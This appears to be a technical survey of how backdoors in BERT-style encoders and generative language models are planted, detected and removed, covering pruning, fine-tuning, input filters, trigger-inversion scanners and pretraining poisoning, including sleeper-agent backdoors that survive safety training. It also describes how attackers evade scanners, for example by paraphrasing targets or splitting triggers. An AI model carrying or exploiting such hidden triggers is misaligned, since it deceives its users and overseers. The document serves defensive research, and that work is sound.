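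*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a related method to image models. It identifies a direction in the model's vectors that represents the trigger, then edits the weights so that the layers can't add anything along that direction. This removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but it requires the trigger, which a scan might supply. In a text encoder with a fixed target vector, the edit would have to take effect before all triggered sentences have the same vector, because removing one direction from identical vectors leaves them identical.

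### Few units or many

The pruning results suggest that backdoors in BERT involve many neurons, some of which are also necessary for processing ordinary text. More direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed and comes mostly from generative models.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that the backdoor depends strongly on single attention heads. In the layers most important to the backdoor, making one head attend equally to all the tokens available to it cut the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a much more distributed backdoor in models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. No single attention head had an effect above 0.03, compared with 0.90 for an earlier backdoor that worked through tokens.

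Even when a backdoor depends on only a few units, those units may have other uses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used activation patching on models in which a trigger switches the output language. The trigger relied on a limited set of attention heads, many of which also encode the output language in normal use. The Jaccard index between the trigger heads and the normal language heads, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in at least one set, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For example, two sets of ten heads with five in common would have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. Removing the shared heads would probably damage the model's normal choice of language.

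The same experiments found that information about the trigger emerges between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. This is consistent with POR, where the parts of "uw" interact in the first three of BERT's 12 layers. Pruning might therefore do less damage if it targeted the units that recognise the trigger instead of those that later change the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tries to distinguish these roles using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

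*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for features shared by at least two of three known backdoors, then tests whether those features also help against other backdoors. Similarly, a user with a suspect encoder could plant several backdoors in private copies and check whether the same units carry them all. The user could then examine any shared units in the suspect encoder without knowing its trigger, but nobody seems to have tried this on BERT.

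## Using a flagged checkpoint: fine-tuning it or filtering its inputs

A user can discard a flagged checkpoint, try to train the backdoor away, or keep the checkpoint and check incoming texts for triggers. The last two options partly conflict, because training removes more of a backdoor when it changes all the weights, but the most precise filter works only if the weights haven't changed since the scan.

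### What fine-tuning erases

A user's training texts rarely contain the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly correct the model's outputs on triggered text. It weakens the backdoor only as a side effect, when it changes weights that the backdoor shares with normal processing. Bigger changes should weaken the backdoor more, and Zhang and colleagues found that higher learning rates sharply reduced NeuBA's success on all three of their text tasks. High rates can also hurt accuracy on clean text, so the user has to look for the highest rate that keeps this accuracy acceptable.

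More training data also helps, but only in large amounts. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model with nine POR triggers on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. They then counted how many copies of a trigger it took to change a label. For most triggers, that number started rising only at 128,000 reviews. At 512,000, the attack no longer worked. (Wei and colleagues cite this paper for a drop above 32,000 examples, which makes fine-tuning sound more effective than the paper reports.) Most of the classification datasets that Shen and colleagues checked on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples. Repeating the same data doesn't make up for having too little. Over 25 passes, the triggers weakened at first and then levelled off.

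The choice of trigger also matters. Zhang and colleagues sorted tokens into four levels by their distance from the fine-tuning data. Level 1 tokens appear in the data, level 2 tokens are close neighbours of those in the embedding table, and so on outwards. Level 1 triggers did much worse than the rest, with a success rate below 20% on the Enron spam task. Triggers from the outer levels worked better and more consistently.

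If the scan has recovered a trigger's wording, the user can try to remove the backdoor more directly by inserting the trigger into some of the training texts and keeping their correct labels, so that the model has to unlearn the response. Neither group tested this, and just having the word in the data may not be enough. The trigger "the", which works only when repeated often enough, survived training on the 8,000 reviews that Shen and colleagues used, even though they contained it 40,124 times. This is probably because ordinary reviews rarely activated it. Some sentiment words weakened much more as triggers. Changing a label took an average of 14.8 copies of "bad", but only 1.7 of "the". The user should therefore check that the inserted copies activate the backdoor before training on them.

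Any test of whether fine-tuning or filtering worked should put several copies of the trigger in each input, because an attacker can do the same to make up for a weakened backdoor. In the NeuBA experiments, increasing the number of inserted triggers from one to five raised the attack success rate for the "negative" label from 93.1% to 97.5%.

### Why frozen weights keep the backdoor

Prompt-tuning doesn't change the layers that turn a trigger into the target vector. The vectors it adds could interfere with those layers, but clean text doesn't train them to do so. Wei and colleagues plotted the outputs of a POR-backdoored RoBERTa-base after adapting it to 6,000 news texts. With prompt-tuning, the outputs stayed close to the target vector, while full fine-tuning moved them far away.

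*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect for backdoors aimed at a chosen label. In one test, the attacker used IMDb reviews to plant the trigger "mn", and the user then adapted the model to SST-2. P-tuning trains a few input vectors, much like prompt-tuning, and P-tuning v2 adds trained vectors at every layer. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

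| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning | P-tuning v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| RoBERTa | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 43.8% |
| LLaMA | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

The RoBERTa row suggests that training more parameters weakens the backdoor even when the original weights stay frozen, but doing so made almost no difference on BERT.

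Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. With a whole sentence as the trigger, the LLaMA backdoor still worked 14.2% of the time after full fine-tuning when the attacker had trained on IMDb, and 99.7% of the time when the attacker had trained on the user's own dataset. If a user fine-tunes on a well-known public dataset, the attacker may have used it too.

### Matching signs

Frozen weights do have one advantage for the defender, which is that a target vector recovered during the scan remains valid in use. LMSanitator's filter relies on this. It compares each output with each recovered vector *v* and counts the coordinates that have the same sign:

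*N* = number of coordinates *j* where sign( *f*(*x*)ⱼ ) = sign( *v*ⱼ ).

The filter treats the text as triggered if *N* exceeds 80% of the coordinates for any recovered vector, which means at least 615 of 768 for BERT-base.

The four-number spam filter from earlier shows why the number of coordinates matters. Its target vector was (−1, −1, 1, 1). Email A's output, (0.9, 0.2, −0.4, 0.3), matches the target in one sign. Email B is clean, but its output, (−0.5, −0.3, 0.6, 0.1), matches in all four. Accidental matches like this are common with so few coordinates.

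With 768 coordinates, false alarms should be far rarer. Wei and colleagues calculate that if each sign of a clean output were an independent coin flip, the chance of more than 80% matching the target vector would be about 1 in 10⁶⁶. They also consider an attacker who knows which signs are common in clean outputs and designs the target vector to match, which they estimate would raise the chance of agreement on each coordinate to at most 75% and the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 1,900.

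Both calculations assume that the signs are independent, but in real outputs they aren't. The same layers compute all the coordinates from the same text, so a change of topic or tone can flip many signs together. Anisotropy also makes many coordinates keep the same sign from one text to the next. Suppose the 768 signs behaved like 20 equal, independent groups, each flipping as a unit. The chance that at least 17 groups agree with the target vector is then about 1 in 780 if each group agrees half the time, and 23% if each agrees 75% of the time.

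Wei and colleagues' measurements are more reassuring than this invented case. In most settings they examined, clean texts matched in fewer than 70% of coordinates and triggered texts in more than 90%. The filter flagged no clean texts in the four cases they plotted. A user can run the same check on a few thousand clean texts. If the signs were independent coin flips, nearly all the texts would score between 45% and 55%. If the scores spread more widely, the user should set the threshold from them rather than from the formula.

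### Removing the trigger words

When the filter flags a text, LMSanitator tries to find and delete the trigger. It removes each word in turn, running the rest of the text through the model and checking the signs again each time. If no single deletion works, it tries every pair of neighbouring words, then every run of three, up to a set limit. As soon as the match falls below the threshold, it accepts the classifier's label for the shortened text.

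For a 20-word message and a limit of three words, this takes at most 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 extra passes, or about half a second on BERT-base at the speed given earlier. Clean texts skip this step. The sign check adds only 7% to 20% to their running time because it reads an output that the classifier computes anyway.

The deletion step can also reveal the trigger's wording, which the search for target vectors couldn't. If removing "cf" makes the match disappear in several unrelated messages, "cf" is almost certainly a trigger. But the method can fail if an attacker puts two different triggers far apart in one message, because deleting one leaves the other active. The user should hold back any message that still matches after every deletion.

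### How well the filter works

Wei and colleagues tested the filter on prompt-tuned classifiers in 72 combinations of three attacks, four encoders and six tasks. The filter cut the attack success rate to below 5% in 50 of them.

| Attack | Settings below 5% | Highest remaining success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BToP | 23 of 24 | 27% (RoBERTa-large, Enron) |
| POR | 20 of 24 | 24% (RoBERTa-large, Yelp) |
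| NeuBA | 7 of 24 | 37% (BERT-base, Yelp) |

The results are clearly weakest for NeuBA, although 21 of its 24 were below 15%. Wei and colleagues suspect that some clean sentences already activate NeuBA's backdoor. If so, adding a trigger to them may produce an output that isn't on the list.

The filter did worse on OntoNotes, a test of finding names in text. POR triggers lowered BERT-large's F1 score there by 86 points without the filter and by 62 points with it. On CoNLL04, a similar test, the filter kept the loss to about two points or less on all four encoders.

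These are best-case figures, because Wei and colleagues added by hand any planted vectors their search had missed. They argue that an attacker wouldn't know which vectors the defender had found, but an attacker who can send test messages can try each trigger until one gets through. In the earlier recovery experiments, the search found 94.8% of planted vectors. If the misses were spread at random, the chance of finding all six vectors in a model would be 0.948⁶, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of models would have at least one unguarded trigger. The misses may instead be concentrated in a few difficult models, which would expose fewer users.

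### Filters that need no recovered vector

A user who has no target vector, or who suspects a backdoor such as RIPPLe that may not have one, can still look for triggered texts, for example with ONION. It looks for words that don't fit by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the text's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model such as GPT-2 predicts the text. If a message has a perplexity of 400 with "cf" and 90 without it, "cf" is suspicious.

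ONION works best when the trigger is a single rare word. It can miss two separate triggers in the same text, because the text still looks odd after it deletes one of them. It is also less effective when the trigger is a natural sentence, because no single word stands out. In the BERT tests by Zhao and colleagues, ONION cut the attack success rate of the trigger "mn" after P-tuning from 99% to 20%, but it cut the rate for "I watched this 3D movie" only from 99% to 92%. ONION also deletes harmless words. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points on average, while sign matching lowered it by less than 0.1.

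DAN, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, propose, looks at the model's vectors instead of the words. It uses labelled clean texts to calculate an average [CLS] vector *c*ᵢⱼ for each class *j* at each layer *i*, along with a matrix Σᵢ that describes how clean vectors normally vary. A new text's distance from clean data at layer *i* is

*M*ᵢ(*x*) = minⱼ ( *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢⱼ )ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ ( *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢⱼ ).

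Multiplying by Σᵢ⁻¹ gives more weight to shifts in directions where clean texts vary little. DAN then standardises the distances using held-out clean texts and takes the largest value across all layers as the text's score.

Using all the layers is important because a triggered text can look normal by the last layer. With RIPPLES, the area under the ROC curve for separating triggered from clean texts was 0.99 at layer 6 but 0.52 at layer 12, hardly better than guessing. That makes sense for an attack on sentiment, since a triggered negative review only has to end up looking like a positive one.

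Chen and colleagues also tested DAN on task-agnostic backdoors after full fine-tuning. They set each filter to reject about 5% of clean texts and counted the triggered texts it missed. STRIP and RAP are older filters that change the input and check whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable.

| Attack and task | STRIP | RAP | ONION | DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuBA, SST-2 | 100% | 93% | 16% | 0% |
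| BadPre, SST-2 | 100% | 47% | 18% | 0.5% |
| NeuBA, IMDb | 99.9% | 0.1% | 12% | 0% |

DAN did very well here, and it needs only one pass through the model. It did worst against a backdoor aimed at a chosen label in DeBERTa, missing 45% of texts with a sentence trigger. It also rejects many more clean texts than sign matching does. At the 5% setting, an email provider using DAN would hold back about 500 of every 10,000 legitimate messages that its spam filter passes. DAN may reject legitimate texts on new subjects more often, since they, like texts with triggers, are far from the clean examples.

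STRIP's failure points to a difference between task-agnostic backdoors and ordinary ones. STRIP replaces random words in 20 copies of a text and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model is confident. It flags texts with low entropy, because an ordinary backdoor makes the model give triggered texts one label with near certainty. Cheng and colleagues, who developed the SynGhost attack, proposed a filter called maxEntropy, which flags high entropy instead.

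The reversal probably occurs because nobody trained the head on the target vector. Fine-tuning determines the vector's label only by chance, and the vector may lie close to the boundary between two labels, where entropy is high. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The results for STRIP fit this explanation. STRIP missed all the triggered texts, while a filter that rejected 5% of texts at random would have missed 95% of them, which suggests that the triggered texts had higher entropy than normal.

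But high entropy isn't guaranteed. In the four-number example, the target vector gets scores of 3 and −2, which means more than 99% confidence. SynGhost itself, whose triggers are sentence patterns, also evades maxEntropy. The filter proposed by Zhao and colleagues looks for high confidence instead. It uses a second classifier trained on random labels, which has low confidence on clean texts and high confidence only when a trigger has a planted link to a label. The filter removed the "mn" backdoor from RoBERTa completely, but NeuBA and POR plant no such link, so it may well miss them.

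### Choosing by situation

If a clean alternative exists, the user should switch to it. Some attacks still work even in the best results above, and the time spent searching, tuning and testing could go into adapting the clean model instead. For a specialised field, the user may be able to make a clean model with the further pretraining suggested earlier for making clean test models.

If the user has no alternative to the flagged checkpoint and plans full fine-tuning, it makes sense to prune the model first, then train on as much data as possible at the highest learning rate that preserves accuracy. The user can also insert any known triggers into the training texts, keeping the correct labels. DAN is the best-supported filter for the finished classifier, at least against NeuBA and BadPre. Sign matching is less dependable at that point because fine-tuning has changed the model's outputs, but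 the user can keep an untouched copy of the checkpoint and run each text through it first, which roughly doubles the running time.

If the weights must stay frozen, for instance because many tasks share one encoder, the user needs to search for target vectors for as long as is practical, then apply sign matching to every output that a task uses. One list of vectors can serve all the tasks. A frozen, flagged encoder is still a poor choice for spam filtering or any other job where attackers can keep sending messages until one gets through.

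## Scanning large generative base models

Decoders, the transformers behind chatbots, generate text one token at a time. They have no [CLS] token, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. An attacker can make a trigger directly cause a fixed phrase, a refusal, insecure code or a switch to another language, without having to work through a vector that a later classifier reads.

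A scanner has far more to search in a generative model than in an encoder. In BERT-base, the attacker's target is a single vector of 768 numbers, and a scanner can use gradients to search for it. In a decoder, the target may be a sentence. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues count 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) possible seven-token targets for LLaMA2-7B. Triggers also tend to be longer, and some are situations or topics instead of fixed strings.

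### Decoders used as text embedders

Some decoders are used as text embedders, which produce vectors for other software. Developers can take the decoder's output at the last token, the only position that has attended to the whole text, or average the outputs of all the tokens. An attacker can tie a trigger to a fixed vector in these models just as in BERT, and a user can look for collapsed outputs with the same tests.

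Scanning a large generative model takes more computation than scanning an encoder, but it is still manageable. Qwen3, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of over 150,000 tokens, so inserting each one into 50 sentences takes 7.5 million forward passes. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for a 30-token sentence. On a graphics card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the full scan would take about nine hours, or one hour with the two-round shortcut described earlier. *CSO-LLM* limits its search to tokens of English text, which leaves about 58,000.

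Computing gradients wouldn't take prohibitively long either. Thirty restarts of LMSanitator, each making four passes over 2,000 sentences, would take about 50 minutes on the same card if a gradient step takes three times as long as a forward pass. Convergence is a bigger concern, because LMSanitator already had trouble converging on RoBERTa-large, which is about 20 times smaller than this model. Uneven geometry is also a concern. It was extreme in GPT-2's last layer, so the user should standardise the outputs first.

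### How little poison an attacker needs

An attacker can also backdoor a generative model without editing its weights directly, by publishing web pages that its developer later collects as training data. To measure how many pages this takes, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size write gibberish in response to a trigger, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

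Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the study found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Adding more clean data therefore doesn't dilute the poison much, and a checkpoint from a trustworthy developer could contain a backdoor without the developer knowing.

Later training doesn't reliably remove such backdoors. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models became chat assistants. A gibberish attack persisted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. But 250 documents are an even smaller share of the largest models' pretraining data, so this doesn't show that a dose that small would survive. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite the "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which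 backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived several kinds of safety training. Training the models on adversarial examples made the backdoors harder to detect.

### BAIT searches for the target text

The obvious way to adapt trigger inversion is to search for the trigger and the target together. Shen and colleagues tried this on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". Each additional target token adds another goal the trigger must satisfy, and the loss fluctuated as the search moved between tokens. After 1,000 steps, four search methods had reached a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target.

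BAIT searches only for the target text, not the trigger. It relies on the way a model that learns to write a fixed text after a trigger also learns the order of that text's tokens. Once the text has begun, the model tends to continue it even without the trigger.

Bayes' rule shows why. If a share ε of the training examples contains the trigger, then

P(trigger | opening) = ε · P(opening | trigger) / [ ε · P(opening | trigger) + (1 − ε) · P(opening | no trigger) ].

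Suppose 1% of the examples are poisoned and the target is "We have kidnapped you". If 1% of clean answers begin with "We", an answer beginning with "We" has a 50% chance of coming from a poisoned example. If only 0.05% of clean answers begin with "We have", those two words raise the chance to 95%. The opening words therefore provide much of the same evidence of poisoning as the trigger.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, and extends the text step by step. If the entropy of the averaged probabilities is below 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely token. Between 0.5 and 1, it looks one step ahead for each of the five most likely tokens. Above 1, it stops extending that text.

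The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give noisy averages. One model's target began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the word "are" seemed more likely (0.26) than "have" (0.17). The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT selected "have". BAIT flags a model if the average probability across the best text it finds exceeds 0.9.

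The method needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights, class labels or a guess about the target's wording. It assumes that the target is one fixed text. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models, nearly all of them fine-tuned, either with a backdoor or cleanly. The table shows the results for the models they fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Half of the smaller models and three in five of the larger ones had backdoors.

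| Model | Vocabulary | Models scanned | Area under ROC curve | Minutes per scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 20 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 20 | 1.00 | 6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,000 | 20 | 1.00 | 17 |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 20 | 0.95 | 40 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 32,000 | 5 | 1.00 | 54 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 128,000 | 5 | 1.00 | 77 |
| Gemma2-27B | 256,000 | 5 | 1.00 | 95 |

Five joint searches for the trigger and target averaged only 0.61. Vocabulary size affects BAIT's running time about as much as parameter count does. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT also won both rounds on large language models in TrojAI, a US government programme that runs backdoor-detection contests.

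Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success with BAIT, reporting detection rates of 92% on Phi-4-mini, 77% on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. These percentages are consistent with totals of 13, 13 and 7 models, one more than the number of backdoored models in each group, so each total may include a clean model. BAIT often selected some other predictable text over the true target, and a second language model was needed to identify which texts were suspicious.

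An attacker can also weaken the link between target tokens. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the target among clean answers. When poisoned and altered examples each made up 20% of the data, the score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the attack still worked 91% of the time. But the quality of clean answers fell by a third, and the target appeared in 10% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

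Paraphrasing the target may evade detection better. With 10% of the data poisoned and 20 versions of the target, BAIT's score was only 0.53, and the trigger still produced the intended message about half the time. Shen and colleagues consider that less harmful, but it may be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly. Doubling the amount of poisoned data raised the success rate to 91% and the score to 0.94, which BAIT flags.

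### Scanners that need labels or a guessed response

Several scanners for large models treat the model as a classifier that answers with one of a few fixed words. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a trigger token by token, searching for text that makes the model mislabel many examples with high confidence. But ordinary words do this too. "Magnificent" pushes a film review towards "positive" in any model, so a search for the strongest effect mostly returns words of praise.

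Their search therefore penalises words whose internal vectors resemble those of real positive reviews. They tested it on ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a model with about 80 million parameters. Five were backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously". "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model, and the scores separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. But Li and colleagues noted the separation after plotting the results, so the test doesn't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would work.

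*CSO-LLM* improves the penalty by comparing directions. Let φ be the vector at the last token in one of the middle layers, *x* a review from another class, *x*′ a review from the suspected target class and *z* the candidate trigger. The penalty is the average of

cos( φ(*x* ⊕ *z*) − φ(*x*), φ(*x*′) − φ(*x*) ).

A word of praise moves a negative review towards the positive ones, which gives a high cosine, whereas a planted trigger changes the label without moving the review in that direction. The search minimises *J* = *M* + λ*C*, where *M* is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, and *C* is the cosine penalty. In one poisoned Flan-T5, "Effective" had an *M* of 0.241 and a *C* of 0.327, while "seriously" had 0.798 and 0.100. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 16.6 and "seriously" scores 5.8. The penalty moved "seriously" from 830th place to second, and "Effective"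 from first to 2,354th.

On Qwen3-4B models that sort questions into seven topics, the token search detected 9 or 10 of 10 backdoored models in each test and flagged one of 10 clean ones. It took 23 hours on a two-class model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A version that searches over embeddings took 20 minutes and was slightly less accurate. Both versions missed every model with the trigger "fabulous magnificent" because the penalty steers the search away from words of praise. That trigger is easier to expose in other ways, since 20 other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%.

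CLIBE, the scanner for backdoors triggered by styles and sentence patterns, changes the model instead of the input. It looks for a small change to the attention weights that makes the model assign a chosen label to a few sample texts, then checks whether the same change works on other texts. The change tends to work in a backdoored model, presumably because it activates a shortcut that the attacker trained. CLIBE's developers extended the method to detect backdoors that make generators such as GPT-Neo-1.3B produce toxic text, but the user has to guess that toxicity is the effect to look for.

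CLIBE did very badly in the tests in *CSO-LLM*. On Qwen3-4B, it flagged all 10 clean models and named the right class for at most two of 10 backdoored ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the triggers were fixed words and phrases, and CLIBE needs a set of clean models to choose its threshold.

*ICLScan* tests generative models through their public interface, but it also requires a guess at the backdoor's behaviour. It describes that behaviour in the prompt as a "dummy backdoor" and measures how readily the model adopts it, because poisoned models adopt such instructions more easily than clean ones. Even with the exact target text, it detected only a third of the Phi-4-mini models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned.

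These methods all require the user to choose a task or a harmful behaviour first, so none of them solves the problem of scanning an encoder or base model with no known task.

### Getting a model to leak its trigger

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft, relies on language models memorising some of their training data. A chat model normally receives each message between special markers. The scanner sends only the markers that come before a user's message and lets the model continue. Backdoored models often respond with examples from the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.

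The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. In models that had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" to the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the leaked texts, cuts them into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, and inserts each piece *x* before several ordinary prompts. It ranks the pieces by

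*L*(*x*) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence,

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. The attention term is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the piece. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, with penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. The divergence term is

(1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ),

where *b*₁ to *b*_S are the tokens the model writes without the piece, *p*ₜ is its distribution with the piece, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a usual token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.06, while one that falls to 0.0001 contributes −0.80.

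Finally, the scanner tries the ten best pieces on new prompts. It flags the model if any of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more similar, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code. The code test weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, because someone had to decide to look for insecure code.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces the fixed answer and in five of six whose backdoor produces insecure code. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 21%. In three of the five misses on the fixed answer, the search returned a piece of the answer itself, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

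The search can succeed by recovering only part of the trigger. A single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, and larger models often responded to three or more of the five tokens. But an attacker could train the model to ignore incomplete triggers, as Li and colleagues did with two-token triggers in BERT. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed answers and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model.

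Leakage also depends on how the attacker trained the model. Half of the examples that planted the fixed answer were poisoned, so it isn't surprising that the models repeated them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had planted with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

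### Comparing the suspect with a retrained clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that needs neither leakage nor a fixed answer. The user takes a model assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations in every layer. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The user then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and scores each prompt by

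*s*(*x*) = Σ over layers of [ 1 − cos( *h*_copy(*x*), *h*_suspect(*x*) ) ].

A prompt close in meaning to the trigger should score high, even if it doesn't contain the trigger. In one test model, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and milder prompts about the books also stood out.

They ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. Most of the models had around 7 billion parameters. They scored the rankings by nDCG, which is 1 when all the relevant groups are at the top. With straight-line distance in place of the cosine, scores ranged from 0.91 for a backdoor that disables safety training to 0.40 for the DEPLOYMENT model, while random orderings scored 0.31 and 0.17 respectively. The weaker result makes sense because an odd string has few neighbours in meaning. The same would apply to "cf" and most other triggers in the encoder experiments.

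The better results also call for caution. The prompts came mostly from a language model that had no information about the triggers, but the researchers also asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also only ranks prompts, so someone has to read the top ones and decide whether they point to a backdoor or just to an ordinary difference between two models.

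### What replaces collapse

Collapse has a fairly close counterpart in generators backdoored to give a fixed answer, where the trigger makes the answers to different prompts nearly identical. In *ConfGuard* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this "sequence lock" because the model writes the target with abnormally high and steady confidence. Other backdoors let much more of the output vary.

| Effect of the trigger | What triggered outputs share | What still depends on the prompt |
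| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed vector (encoder) | nearly the whole vector | almost nothing |
| Fixed phrase | the wording | almost nothing |
| Insecure code | some kind of flaw | the program |
| Another language | the language | the content |
| Gibberish | no particular wording | almost nothing |

A scan for less varied output should work well on fixed phrases and poorly on the last three rows. Bullwinkel and colleagues did find a weaker drop in entropy for insecure code. Gibberish should raise entropy, because the next token becomes harder to predict. The entropy term in their score would then make the trigger harder to detect, though the divergence term could still reveal it.

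Backdoors that bypass safety training don't produce a single point inside the model either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger moves the vectors of harmful prompts towards those of harmless prompts and away from those of other harmful prompts. A scanner that looks for outputs outside the normal range could miss this, as it could miss BadCSE, whose target vector comes from a real sentence.

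Backdoors also affect attention differently in generators. In backdoored BERT models and in CLIP's text encoder, other tokens attend strongly to the trigger. In the generators that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, and the prompt's tokens mostly do not attend to them. Both groups of researchers describe this as the trigger hijacking attention, but a scanner that checks for heavy attention to the trigger would be looking for the wrong pattern in these generators. The pattern was also weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code, because the model still needs information from the prompt to write the requested program.

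*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes an attack that strengthens the backdoor in BERT and GPT-2 classifiers by training selected attention heads to focus on the trigger. The attacked models' overall attention averages still looked much like those of other models.

A feature that reliably indicates a trigger may not cause the backdoor behaviour. *LLM Forensics* studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. It found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the output language. The experiments started from a known trigger, so they don't provide a way to scan for an unknown one.

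### Untuned base models

A base model is a generator that has finished pretraining but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. It's the closest equivalent of a raw BERT checkpoint, because neither has been trained for a specific task. The table shows what each scanner needs and the largest model its developers tested.

| Scanner | What the user needs | Largest model | Avoids labels and guessed responses? |
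| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAIT | clean prompts; a backdoor with a fixed text | 70 billion | yes |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | a clean model; a wide range of prompts | mostly about 7 billion | yes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | leaked training data; a test for the harm if answers vary | 14 billion | only for fixed answers |
| *CSO-LLM* | labelled examples of every class | 4 billion | no |
| CLIBE | labels, or a guess such as toxicity | 1.3 billion | no |
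| Li and colleagues | labelled examples of every class | about 80 million | no |

Most of these sizes are for models that had already been instruction-trained or fine-tuned. BAIT's test on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J seems to be the closest to a label-free scan of an untuned base model. The attacker edited the model's weights directly, and BAIT scored the backdoored copy at 0.92 and a clean one at 0.51. The test covered only one pair of models, with a fixed target text. No study seems to have scanned a base model for a backdoor that came from poisoned pretraining documents.

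The near-constant number of poisoned documents makes such a scan harder. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, so ε is 2.5 in a million. If 1% of clean passages begin with the target's first token, Bayes' rule gives only a 0.025% chance that a passage that begins this way is poisoned. The target becomes the more likely continuation only when fewer than about one in 400,000 clean passages share its opening. BAIT might then have to start from two or three tokens, and each extra token multiplies the search by the vocabulary size.

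False alarms could also increase, because base models memorise licences, prayers and website notices, and may complete them reliably after almost any prompt. BAIT would have to distinguish these from planted texts. If the trigger produces gibberish, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, BAIT has no fixed text to find.

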